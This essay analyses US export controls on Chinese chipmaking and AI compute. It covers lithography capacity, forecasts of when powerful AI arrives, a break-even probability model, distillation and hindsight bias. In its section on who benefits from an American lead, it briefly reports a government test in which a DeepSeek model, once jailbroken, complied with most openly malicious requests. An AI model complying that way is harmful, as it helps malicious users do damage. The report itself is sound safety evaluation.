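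Some of the machines went to fabs that were supposed to make older chips. According to Lianhe Zaobao, CTS thinks fabs could get around this limit by upgrading the old production line, moving a machine or its key parts to a restricted factory, or carrying half-finished wafers between sites.

The American Enterprise Institute made a separate estimate, based on a machine that prints 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million passes a year if it never stops. The institute concludes that the roughly 90 machines bought in 2024 alone could support several million 7-nanometre wafers a year. By the industry estimate CSIS used, SMIC's entire 14- and 7-nanometre capacity in 2023 was about 420,000 wafers. Such ceilings can be far above what a chipmaker achieves.

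### Whether a tighter ban would bring Chinese machines sooner

ASML responds that a ban would help its future competitors. Its finance chief said in October that the MATCH Act would push China to build its own tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. ASML has a financial interest in giving this warning because it would lose the Chinese sales, but others make the same argument in more detail.

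lithos_graphein points to Nikon, whose immersion machines are as good as ASML's in this engineer's view and still cannot get into advanced fabs. A chipmaker sets up its process around one supplier's machines and has little reason to change. Selling some ASML machines to China therefore blocks Chinese toolmakers from the market. A ban would remove that barrier, and the data that Aishengna could mine from the abandoned machines are what ASML uses to improve its designs. lithos_graphein thinks that time is on Washington's side and sees no urgency for a ban.

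AI Futures Project, which is much less opposed to controls, accepts part of this argument, because a new toolmaker cannot improve without wafers to practise on. A ban would give Aishengna customers who had no other supplier.

Much of this has already happened, which weakens the argument. Beijing founded Aishengna a month before the first Dutch licence rule took effect and began production while ASML was still delivering machines. A further ban can add only the effort that China would not make anyway. Suppose it cut off 90 machines a year from 2027 to 2031. To break even, Chinese firms would need to make 450 extra machines of similar quality over those five years. If it cut off only 50 a year, they would still need 250 extra.

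In his 2019 brief, Khan advised against controls on 90-nanometre equipment because China was already developing a substitute, and restricting foreign machines risked speeding it up. By the same reasoning, the case for banning immersion machines was stronger in 2019, when China had nothing comparable to ASML's, than it is today, when the state company Aishengna makes a few. There is still a case for a ban, because Aishengna's machines are poor substitutes for ASML's NXT:1980i.

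### Three possible paths and the verdict

If Chinese firms make chips in volume with their own EUV machines by about 2030, the EUV ban will still have denied them the technology for about eleven years after the Dutch licence lapsed. TSMC and Samsung have used it commercially since 2019. The ban would have met its aim for the 2020s, but it would also have led to a rival supplier that might not otherwise exist. The crossing date could then fall in the 2030s, though not immediately, because China would need many machines to catch up with the hundreds that ASML has shipped. A new ban on immersion machines would have come too late to do much, because its effects would begin to show only after 2030. Supporters of the controls would have to argue that the years of delay were valuable in themselves.

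The evidence so far suggests that volume production will come only after 2035. If so, the EUV ban will look like one of the more effective export controls on record, and a crossing date for advanced chips would lie in the 2040s, if it came at all. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, already calls the denial of EUV machines "remarkably successful" because it forced China into years of expensive reverse engineering. The other controls would still need to be judged separately, because China's compute in the meantime would depend on how many immersion machines it had. CNAS complains that sales of those machines are undermining the success.

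China might also reach enough compute without conventional EUV machines. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* calls it a fallacy to assume that China must go from DUV to EUV as the West did. Some of the alternatives look weak, however. In 2025 officials in Hangzhou announced Xizhi, a machine that draws circuits directly on the wafer with an electron beam. It can make lines 8 nanometres wide, but it is slow because the beam works point by point. A 300-millimetre wafer has about 1.1 million billion spots of 8 by 8 nanometres. A beam that covered a billion spots a second would need almost 13 days for one layer, while an immersion machine needs about 13 seconds.

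Researchers at Tsinghua University want to make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a particle accelerator, which would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around. It remains an academic project. The only alternative to EUV in commercial use is multiple passes with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, helped by better packaging and chip designs that suit the process. If that method gives China enough compute, the EUV ban will have kept the machines out of China without achieving its larger aim of slowing Chinese AI.

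The blame would then depend on whose machines China used. If they came from ASML, the decision to keep selling them would be at fault, and a stricter version of the same strategy might have succeeded. If Aishengna supplied most of them, critics who say the controls create competitors would have a much better case. Almost all of the machines are currently ASML's.

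## How the verdict depends on when powerful AI arrives

A ten-year delay in Chinese chipmaking would be worth a great deal to the United States if AI transformed economies and armies during those ten years, and far less if it did so afterwards. People who agree about SMIC and ASML can therefore still disagree about the controls, because they expect decisive AI at different dates. (Decisive AI is AI capable enough that having more compute than a rival when it arrives gives a large and lasting advantage.)

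### The argument in early 2025

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* that if the economy keeps changing at the pace of the last 20 years, the controls are "absolutely guaranteeing that China will win long-term". But he expected AI to change society massively within five or ten years. In that case, he thought America could gain a sizable advantage only by limiting China's compute, because China arguably has more engineers and can build power supplies much faster.

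Lambert explained how China would win if AI came slowly. China is investing heavily in chip production, and given enough time it could make more chips than the rest of the world and sell them to everyone, perhaps with subsidies. Meanwhile, Nvidia and TSMC would have lost the Chinese orders that help pay for each new generation of chips.

"Guaranteeing" is too strong a word, since the crossing date may never come. Patel and Lambert were vague about when powerful AI would arrive. Patel thought someone might have a system worth calling artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028, but that it would cost too much to run for the whole economy to change at once. Lambert added a few years to the dates AI executives gave and estimated 2030 or a little later.

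Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, gave earlier dates. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most probably in 2026 or 2027. He thought that if China could not get those chips, only America and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he accepted that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but called that "almost irrelevant" because he thought the contest would take place by 2030 at the latest. Patel and Amodei agreed that the controls would probably stop working in the long run, and both supported them because they expected powerful AI to arrive first.

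If decisive AI arrives very early, controls may take effect too late. In the exchange in which Erich Grunewald estimated how long controls take to work, his opponent came to accept that new controls on chipmaking machines could affect Chinese AI from about 2030. If decisive AI arrives in 2029 or 2030, as some people expect, a shortage that begins only then won't help. A control helps only if the shortage starts before decisive AI arrives and decisive AI arrives before the crossing date.

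The October 2022 chip ban easily meets the first condition, since its effects should have shown by 2024. The MATCH Act probably doesn't if decisive AI comes before 2030. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028 and wants Washington to close the gaps in the rules on immersion machines. On that timeline, a ban on selling more of those machines would come too late, but a ban on servicing the ones already in China might not, because it could reduce chip output within a year.

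### DeepSeek

DeepSeek prompted much of this debate. In December 2024 the company reported that it had trained a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for only $5.6 million, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). In January it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. Nvidia then lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

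Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers short of compute were learning to use it more efficiently. Amodei thought DeepSeek made the controls "even more existentially important". In a passage quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he described DeepSeek's model as close to American models 7 to 10 months older.

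He also told ChinaTalk that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model 7 to 10 months older should cost 2.2 to 3.2 times less. American companies were then spending tens of millions of dollars on a model. If the comparable American model cost $30 million (an assumed figure), DeepSeek's was 5.4 times cheaper. The trend would explain part of that saving, and DeepSeek's own ingenuity would explain the remaining factor of about two. Brookings was therefore right that DeepSeek had done something new. But DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so American laboratories could use them too, on far more chips.

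It is also unclear how much we can learn about the controls from DeepSeek's success. Amodei, relying on SemiAnalysis, estimated that the company had about 50,000 chips of three kinds. About 10,000 were H100s, which must have reached it through smugglers or shell companies. Others were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and could sell legally until the 2023 rule. The rest were H20s, weaker chips that were still legal. He argued that controls could never stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips but could stop it from getting a million, because a purchase approaching $100 billion is hard to hide.

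Lambert also distinguished between the chips needed to train a model and those needed to run it. DeepSeek's training run used about 2,000 chips, and Patel noted that Meta had used only 16,000 of its 400,000 to train its Llama model. A determined company can nearly always find enough chips to train one good model. Serving that model to hundreds of millions of people, or running a large number of AI agents, takes far more chips. Lambert thought that limiting how much AI China could run was a much easier goal than stopping it from building AGI, and didn't depend on how AGI is defined.

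### Compute at the end of 2026

AI companies have since moved from tens of thousands of chips to hundreds of thousands, which allows a better test of the controls. China has an estimated 2.8 million or so H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of America's compute, but this figure is quite uncertain. It is based on ChinaTalk's count of the computing work Chinese firms do, and on the assumption that only 20 per cent of China's AI chips are busy at any moment. If the share were 10 per cent, the estimate would be 5.6 million, and if it were 30 per cent, 1.9 million.

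80,000 Hours puts America's AI computing power at about 16 times China's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, uses the same number to compare the leading American and Chinese laboratories, including the computing power the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The figure probably measures this gap between laboratories. The gap in production is wider, at about 50 to 1 according to 80,000 Hours, which expects American chips to provide two-thirds of China's compute by the end of 2027.

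Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the compute at one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the power available to the computers from how much heat the rooftop cooling units could remove, and used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips the site would use. They estimated its compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, has about 14 times as much, or some 1.1 million. By that estimate, one American site has about 40 per cent as much compute as the whole of China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

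Huawei is not catching up with Nvidia on volume either. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make about 25 times less compute than Nvidia. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Huawei about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output if it has only Chinese memory.

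DeepSeek is meanwhile moving to Huawei's chips. When it released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, there were rumours that it had trained the model without Nvidia's software. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the most important question about such claims as how far off training leading models entirely on Chinese hardware is. The evidence is better for running models on Huawei's chips than for training them. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

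Huawei thus gains a demanding customer that might otherwise have stayed with Nvidia, as critics of the controls predicted. But Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company lacked the capacity "to even satisfy the demand in China", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The chip Huawei plans for 2029 would be less than half as fast at training as the one Nvidia is releasing this year.

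### The gap between models

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than you would expect from the compute figures. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In the autumn of 2026, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* put the gap at three to six months, and 80,000 Hours has since put it at six and a half. ChinaTalk estimates six to seven months for released models and would add about two more, because American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies rush theirs out.

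Sources disagree about whether China's lag in AI is growing or shrinking. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that it could grow to nine months. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found the opposite trend in models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Mozilla estimated that these open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. The length of task they could manage was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months.

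The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates from how AI has improved with compute in the past that a 16-fold compute advantage should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling counts the same, each adds about 3.25 months. The Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if America sold China three million H200 chips in 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so China's compute would rise from about 2.8 million to 5.8 million H100-equivalents. That would roughly halve the ratio of American to Chinese compute and shorten America's lead by three or four months.

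### The break-even probability

The timing argument becomes easier to assess with some algebra. Suppose the controls gain the United States V if decisive AI arrives before the crossing date and lose it L if it arrives after. If p is the probability of "before", then

expected effect = pV − (1 − p)L,

which is positive when

p > L / (V + L).

The controls have a net benefit if p is above 50 per cent when V equals L, above 25 per cent when V is three times L, and above about 9 per cent when V is ten times L.

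These thresholds assume there will be a crossing date. If the chance of one is only 50 per cent, late AI leads to the loss L only half the time, and the threshold for V = 3L falls from 25 to about 14 per cent.

To get p from a forecast, assume for simplicity that decisive AI is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't arrived yet. Then

p = 1 − 0.5^(n/m),

where n is the number of years until the crossing date and m the number until the forecaster's median date, the date by which decisive AI is as likely as not to have arrived. The table uses Anthropic's date of 2028, Lambert's "2030 or a little after" read as 2031, and an invented sceptic with a median of 2060. The sceptic stands in for people such as those at Brookings who argued in 2026 that AI had reached a plateau and gave no date. All years are counted from their end. Treating these dates as medians for decisive AI is a liberty,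 since Lambert was talking about AGI and Anthropic about transformative AI.

| Median date for decisive AI | Chance it comes before a crossing in 2030 | Chance it comes before a crossing in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 (Anthropic) | 75% | 97% |
| 2031 (Lambert) | 43% | 75% |
| 2060 (invented sceptic) | 8% | 18% |

If V is three times L, Anthropic and Lambert should support the controls in both columns and the sceptic should oppose them in both, even if all three agree about SMIC's yields and Huawei's output. If V only equals L, Lambert should oppose the controls if he expects the crossing in 2030 and support them if he expects it in 2036. Lithography forecasts therefore matter most to people who expect powerful AI neither very early nor very late.

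The formula also shows that Patel was stricter than he needed to be. If V is three times L and the crossing date is 2036, the break-even median is about 2050. Someone who thinks decisive AI is equally likely to arrive before or after 2050 should be roughly indifferent to the controls, and anyone with an earlier median should favour them. This is because even a person with a median of 2045 thinks there is a substantial chance of decisive AI in the next ten years.

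In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer wrote in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that recent updates suggested decisive AI might come sooner than people had thought. An earlier arrival raises p for the chip bans, which already work. For new rules on chipmaking machines, it also raises the chance that decisive AI arrives before they have any effect. Suppose the MATCH Act began to weaken Chinese AI at the end of 2031. With a median of 2028, there is only an 18 per cent chance that decisive AI would not have arrived by then, so the act would probably never bring this kind of benefit. It would strain American relations with the Netherlands and Japan straight away.

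### Whether there is one decisive date

In the algebra, everything depends on who has more compute on one particular day. Anthropic itself rejects this view and warns that calling the competition a race can wrongly suggest that it has a finish line. It expects a continuing contest over how good the models are, how widely each country uses them, who sells AI to the rest of the world, and how well each society copes with the upheaval AI causes.

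Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argued about the same question in 2026. Huang played down the worry about Chinese military hackers, saying China already has more than enough compute for hacking. According to ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, Patel replied that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand, so the compute for running models matters a great deal. ChinaTalk agrees with Patel and sees no point at which more compute stops being useful to an army.

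If they are right, the controls bring some benefit every year that China has less compute than it would have had, with or without decisive AI. But the reversal still happens. In the earlier invented example, China's total output under the controls catches up after about 11 years. If a unit of compute becomes twice as valuable every two years because AI gets better at using it, the value of China's total catches up after about nine and a half years.

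Huang also asked why China could not connect four or ten times as many weaker chips, since it has plenty of energy and makes, he said, 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* answers that those chips are mostly for cars and washing machines and are no use for AI. China does have the energy, but it helps less than Huang suggests. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones, so a Chinese data centre would need about 2.5 times the power to match an American one. It would also need more chips, and Huawei has none to spare. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips to China, and the evidence here is against him.

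A better reason to doubt that one date will decide everything is that the two countries may want different things. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to put AI to use. Dylan Patel similarly thought the Chinese military might apply a new AI system faster than the American military, as it had done with drones. A country that trails by seven months in building models but takes a year less to put each one to use is ahead in practice. Nobody in this debate has measured well how long either country takes to do that.

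### How long a lead lasts

Powerful AI would be decisive only if the advantage it gave lasted, and the main argument that it would comes from Anthropic. Better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, but they also need compute to run experiments. The company with more compute therefore improves faster, and its lead grows as AI does more of the research. Anthropic thinks America could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months this way.

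The Institute for Progress counts each doubling of the compute ratio as 3.25 months of lead. At that rate, a 12-month lead takes a ratio of about 13, which America roughly has, and a 24-month lead takes about 170. Since nobody expects the ratio to reach 170, the upper end of Anthropic's range depends on AI speeding up AI research, an effect that past data cannot show. Anthropic also competes with Chinese model developers, so tighter controls would help its business.

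ChinaTalk takes nearly the opposite view of military software, where it considers an early advantage short-lived. The example most people had in mind was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. An army that fears such a model can disconnect critical systems from the internet and go back to wired communications, and 80,000 Hours expects China to have an equally good model within months. But even a few months' lead is useful because defenders can fix some vulnerabilities before others find them. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners first, and the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

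### Copying and renting

According to the Institute for Progress, copying explains most of the difference between the 13-month lag predicted from compute and the six or seven months observed. In this kind of copying, called distillation, developers put millions of questions to a stronger model and train their own on the answers. The Hindustan Times cites a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's largest model.

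Chinese firms distill American models on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages that five of them collected from its models in five months. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the practice had spread from universities into industry and that Beijing encourages it. The institute estimates that distillation cuts the lead by about 6.5 months, and 80,000 Hours compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two figures agree, since quadrupling the chips means doubling them twice, which is worth 6.5 months.

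Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of their models' reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the amount of data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects some copiers to find ways round them. ChinaTalk points out that a model's edits and test runs stay visible when it writes code, so copiers can still learn a lot about coding, the area that matters most for building better AI.

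Copying helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it get ahead, because a follower can only copy what the leader has already made. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought distillation would narrow the gap but rarely let the laboratory overtake. Companies also can't distil a model that its developer keeps to itself. If the first decisive AI stays inside an American laboratory for its first months, Chinese companies would have to do without it unless spies stole it, and even then they would need many chips to run it. Copying has therefore probably narrowed the American lead more in ordinary times than it would when decisive AI first arrives.

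Renting is harder to dismiss, because the American rules have not stopped Chinese companies from using Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, forecasts that the compute China rents abroad will reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, as much as China's estimated total now.

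Amodei worried less about China renting chips than buying them, because a government can cut off rented chips at once, while China can keep training new models on chips it owns. Renting also does not help Chinese chipmaking. But the cut-off has to come in time, because the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

All these doubts reduce V. Suppose V starts at three times L, which makes the break-even probability 25 per cent. If an early lead has only an even chance of lasting, V falls to 1.5 times L and the break-even probability rises to 40 per cent. If copying and renting then cancel a third of what remains, V equals L and the break-even probability is 50 per cent. Lambert's 43 per cent chance that powerful AI arrives before a crossing in 2030 would then no longer be enough, but his 75 per cent chance for a crossing in 2036 would be.

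### Who benefits from an American lead

V has so far benefited the United States. Whether it also benefits everyone else depends on what the United States does with its lead.

Amodei argues for this on safety grounds. If the two countries are level, he says, neither can risk slowing down, and opponents of any attempt to regulate AI in America will object that China will pull ahead. A two-year lead would let American companies spend six months of it making their systems safe. Anthropic adds that American companies are more careful. In a test by the American government's AI standards centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year.

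Grunewald's opponent saw the controls as part of the problem. If decisive AI is close, the greatest danger may be that people lose control of it, and preventing that requires cooperation between the governments fighting over chips. Anthropic expects safety talks to go better when America has a large lead. But Amodei understood that Chinese officials had shown little interest when America raised the subject, and America was already ahead then.

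The lead is also much shorter than the two years in Amodei's example. If it is seven to nine months, spending six months on safety leaves one to three. ChinaTalk's December article is more optimistic because Chinese companies depend on copying American models. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to copy it, so the gap might hardly change.

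But somebody has to decide to use the lead to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible" doesn't specify how large a lead is enough either. Amodei credits the controls with giving American companies time they could use to make AI safer, but they will not use it if no lead ever seems long enough.

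## How knowing the result distorts judgment

Anyone who judges the October 2022 rule today knows things that the officials who wrote it could not have known, such as the release of the Mate 60 and of DeepSeek's R1. Psychologists have found that such knowledge can distort judgment in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a known result was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by its result, even when the result was partly luck.

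Someone who says in 2026 that SMIC was always going to make 7-nanometre phone chips may be showing hindsight bias. In March 2020 Gu rejected reports that SMIC was preparing a 7-nanometre process, so its success was not obvious to everyone then. Someone who accepts that nobody could have been sure, but still thinks worse of the officials because SMIC succeeded, may be showing outcome bias.

### One war with four endings

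In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage and estimated how likely each of four endings had been. Four other groups each read the passage with an added sentence that presented a different one of the endings as real. The British won, so three of these groups received a false ending. The table gives the average estimates of the English-speaking students, with 20 in each group.

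| Ending | Estimate without knowing the ending | Estimate by the group that read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the same test with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, people thought an ending was more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

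Students' beliefs about who won also changed which facts they thought were important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one set of students, those who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. People can reread an old report on SMIC in the same way. Its paragraph on imported machines looks like the vital clue after a Chinese breakthrough, and its paragraph on yields does after a setback.

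Some of the rise in the first experiment may be reasonable, because a result can be evidence of what was likely. The results of Fischhoff's next two experiments are harder to justify. He told new participants the ending but asked them to answer as if they did not know it, and their estimates still rose by 9.2 points. He asked others to guess the answers of students who had not been told the ending, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. In a separate study, just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened, and lower ones to the rest.

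FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and an effect size (d) of 0.60, meaning that the two groups' average answers differed by 0.60 times the typical spread within a group. If the answers follow a bell curve, then about two times in three, a randomly chosen person who knows the ending will rate it likelier than a randomly chosen person who doesn't.

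Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference, and their combined estimate was a d of only 0.12, which is close to no effect. Both this study and the other failed attempt looked at symptoms of depression, so the two may not be fully independent. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size in this kind of experiment is quite uncertain. The participants also had no stake in a war from 1814, while most people who argue about chips have a stake in the outcome.

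Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), treats hindsight bias as a form of overconfidence, since people who find the past unsurprising underestimate how much they still have to learn. A member of Congress who thinks the Mate 60 was predictable might then trust their own forecast about the MATCH Act too much. This is plausible, but Silverstein's *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* (2025) found that researchers had long assumed, without empirical evidence, that hindsight bias raises confidence in later decisions.

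### The same operation with different results

Outcome bias is harder to isolate, because a bad result can make people think it was likely and the decision therefore reckless. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, avoided this by telling participants the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

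Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that the result should not count, and the eighth was unsure. Yet those seven had given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

Baron and Hershey also asked participants to judge a man's decision about a gamble. He could take $200 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated his decision at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. So people also count the result of the option the person didn't choose. This makes the chip controls much harder to judge, because nobody can see the result of the policies Washington rejected. People who imagine that SMIC would have thrived with EUV machines will think better of the officials than people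 who imagine it would have made little use of them, even if the officials had the same information in both cases.

In another experiment, outcome bias led people to prefer the worse decision-maker. A fellow student drew a card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to an ordinary deck and drew again. A red card from either deck won money. Switching makes less sense after a red card than after a black one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has many red cards. But after two red cards, 13 participants became more willing to let the student decide for them and one became less willing. After two black cards, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

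The 1988 samples were small. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered repeat of the heart operation experiment with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two results and work out the purpose of the study.

| Group | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Effect size (d) |
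|---|---|---|---|
| Physician decided | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient decided | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| The 44 people who said that results should not count | 1.71 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

A d of 1.10 means there is an almost 80% chance that a random person who read of a success would rate the decision higher than one who read of a failure. These effects are much larger than those in the original study, though Aiyer and colleagues used only one scenario and warn against comparing studies of different designs.

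Most of their participants thought that the result should count. That may be reasonable, because the scenario did not say whether the physician knew more than they did, and a death might suggest that the physician had missed something. But Baron and Hershey had already tested this explanation in 1988. They told 29 students that the physician knew nothing more and would not perform the operation, and left out anyone who thought the result was relevant. The ratings still differed by 2.9 points on the 60-point scale depending on the result, a small gap, but one that appeared among students who did not think the result was relevant.

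### How experts explain a failed forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts, who resemble the people in the chip debate more than students do. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins summarises Tetlock's project, which lasted almost 20 years. Experts rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes for each political or economic question. For some questions, Tetlock also asked how likely an event would be if the expert's own theory was right, and if a rival theory was right. Bayes' theorem then gives how much the expert should change their mind if the event happens.

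For example, an expert might be 80 per cent confident in their own theory and give an event a probability of 20 per cent if it is right and 60 per cent if the rival theory is. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 57 per cent.

Tetlock called experts with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many small ones "foxes". When events surprised them, foxes revised their estimates by about 59 per cent of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs by 19 per cent. In the example, a fox would end at about 67 per cent and a hedgehog at 76 per cent. Experts also misremembered their own forecasts, as Fischhoff and Beyth's participants had.

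Many experts explained away their wrong forecasts instead of changing their minds. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Ignore confident forecasters* (2007), which summarises one of his talks, Tetlock first noticed this when American liberals and conservatives both rationalised their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union in the 1980s. He later heard similar excuses from experts on the Iraq War, who said that events had almost gone their way or that they had made the right mistake. Two other common defences were that only the timing was wrong and that the conditions for the forecast had not been met.

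All four defences are sometimes true, which makes them hard to argue with. The table sorts statements about the chip controls by the defence they resemble. Tetlock studied people defending their own forecasts, but most of the people who made these statements were defending or attacking a policy, and some spoke before there was any failure to explain.

| Defence | Supporter of controls | Critic of controls |
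|---|---|---|
| "It almost happened" | Hogan, December 2023: the Mate 60 was a win for America because yields were low and volumes probably small | Chinese state media, 2023: the phone showed that "extreme suppression" had failed |
| "Only the timing was off" | Mast, 2026: without the tools the MATCH Act covers, China will probably be unable to make its own chips "for years to come" | Baums, 2024: America may gain a temporary advantage, but the controls push China to develop its own technology |
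| "The conditions were not met" | House committee chairs, September 2023: BIS wrote and enforced the rules badly | Brookings, 2026: looser controls may be right if superintelligence is not imminent |
| "It was the right mistake" | Rasser and Wolf, December 2022: foreign firms designing out American parts is a calculated risk | Huang, 2026: China already has more than enough compute for hacking, so sales add little danger |

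**"It almost happened"** is a legitimate defense if something other than the speaker's own theory shows how close the result was. Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence failed by about one percentage point, so a forecaster who had expected Canada to break up could fairly say that it nearly did. Usually there is no vote count to show this. How close a different history looks also depends partly on politics. Bet On It's blog post on Tetlock's research, *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, reports that liberal experts thought relatively minor events could have made the Soviet Union much better.

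Hogan pointed to yields and volumes, which outsiders can at least estimate, but she did not say how low they would have to be for the phone to count as a win for the controls. Chinese state media made the opposite mistake by treating a partial success as a complete one. Raimondo also gave no figure in her first response to the phone, but her alarm a month later looks more like changing her mind than defending a forecast.

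A five-year forecast that comes true after six years was nearly right, and its forecaster can fairly say that only the timing was off. For a forecast that has not yet come true, this defence is fair if the predicted process is visibly under way, the delay is short compared with the original forecast, and the forecaster names a new date. Calling the Chinese media reports of Huawei EUV production in 2025 and 2026 slightly early would stretch the defence, because the known prototype had not made a working chip by December 2025.

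Neither Mast nor Baums gave a date, so a delay could not prove either of them wrong. Amodei did better, because he put dates on both powerful AI and the contest with China. If neither has happened by 2031, he will have been wrong. Among the critics, lithos_graphein, who sees no urgency for a wider ban, predicted that China would not have a machine equal to the banned immersion machines by 2030.

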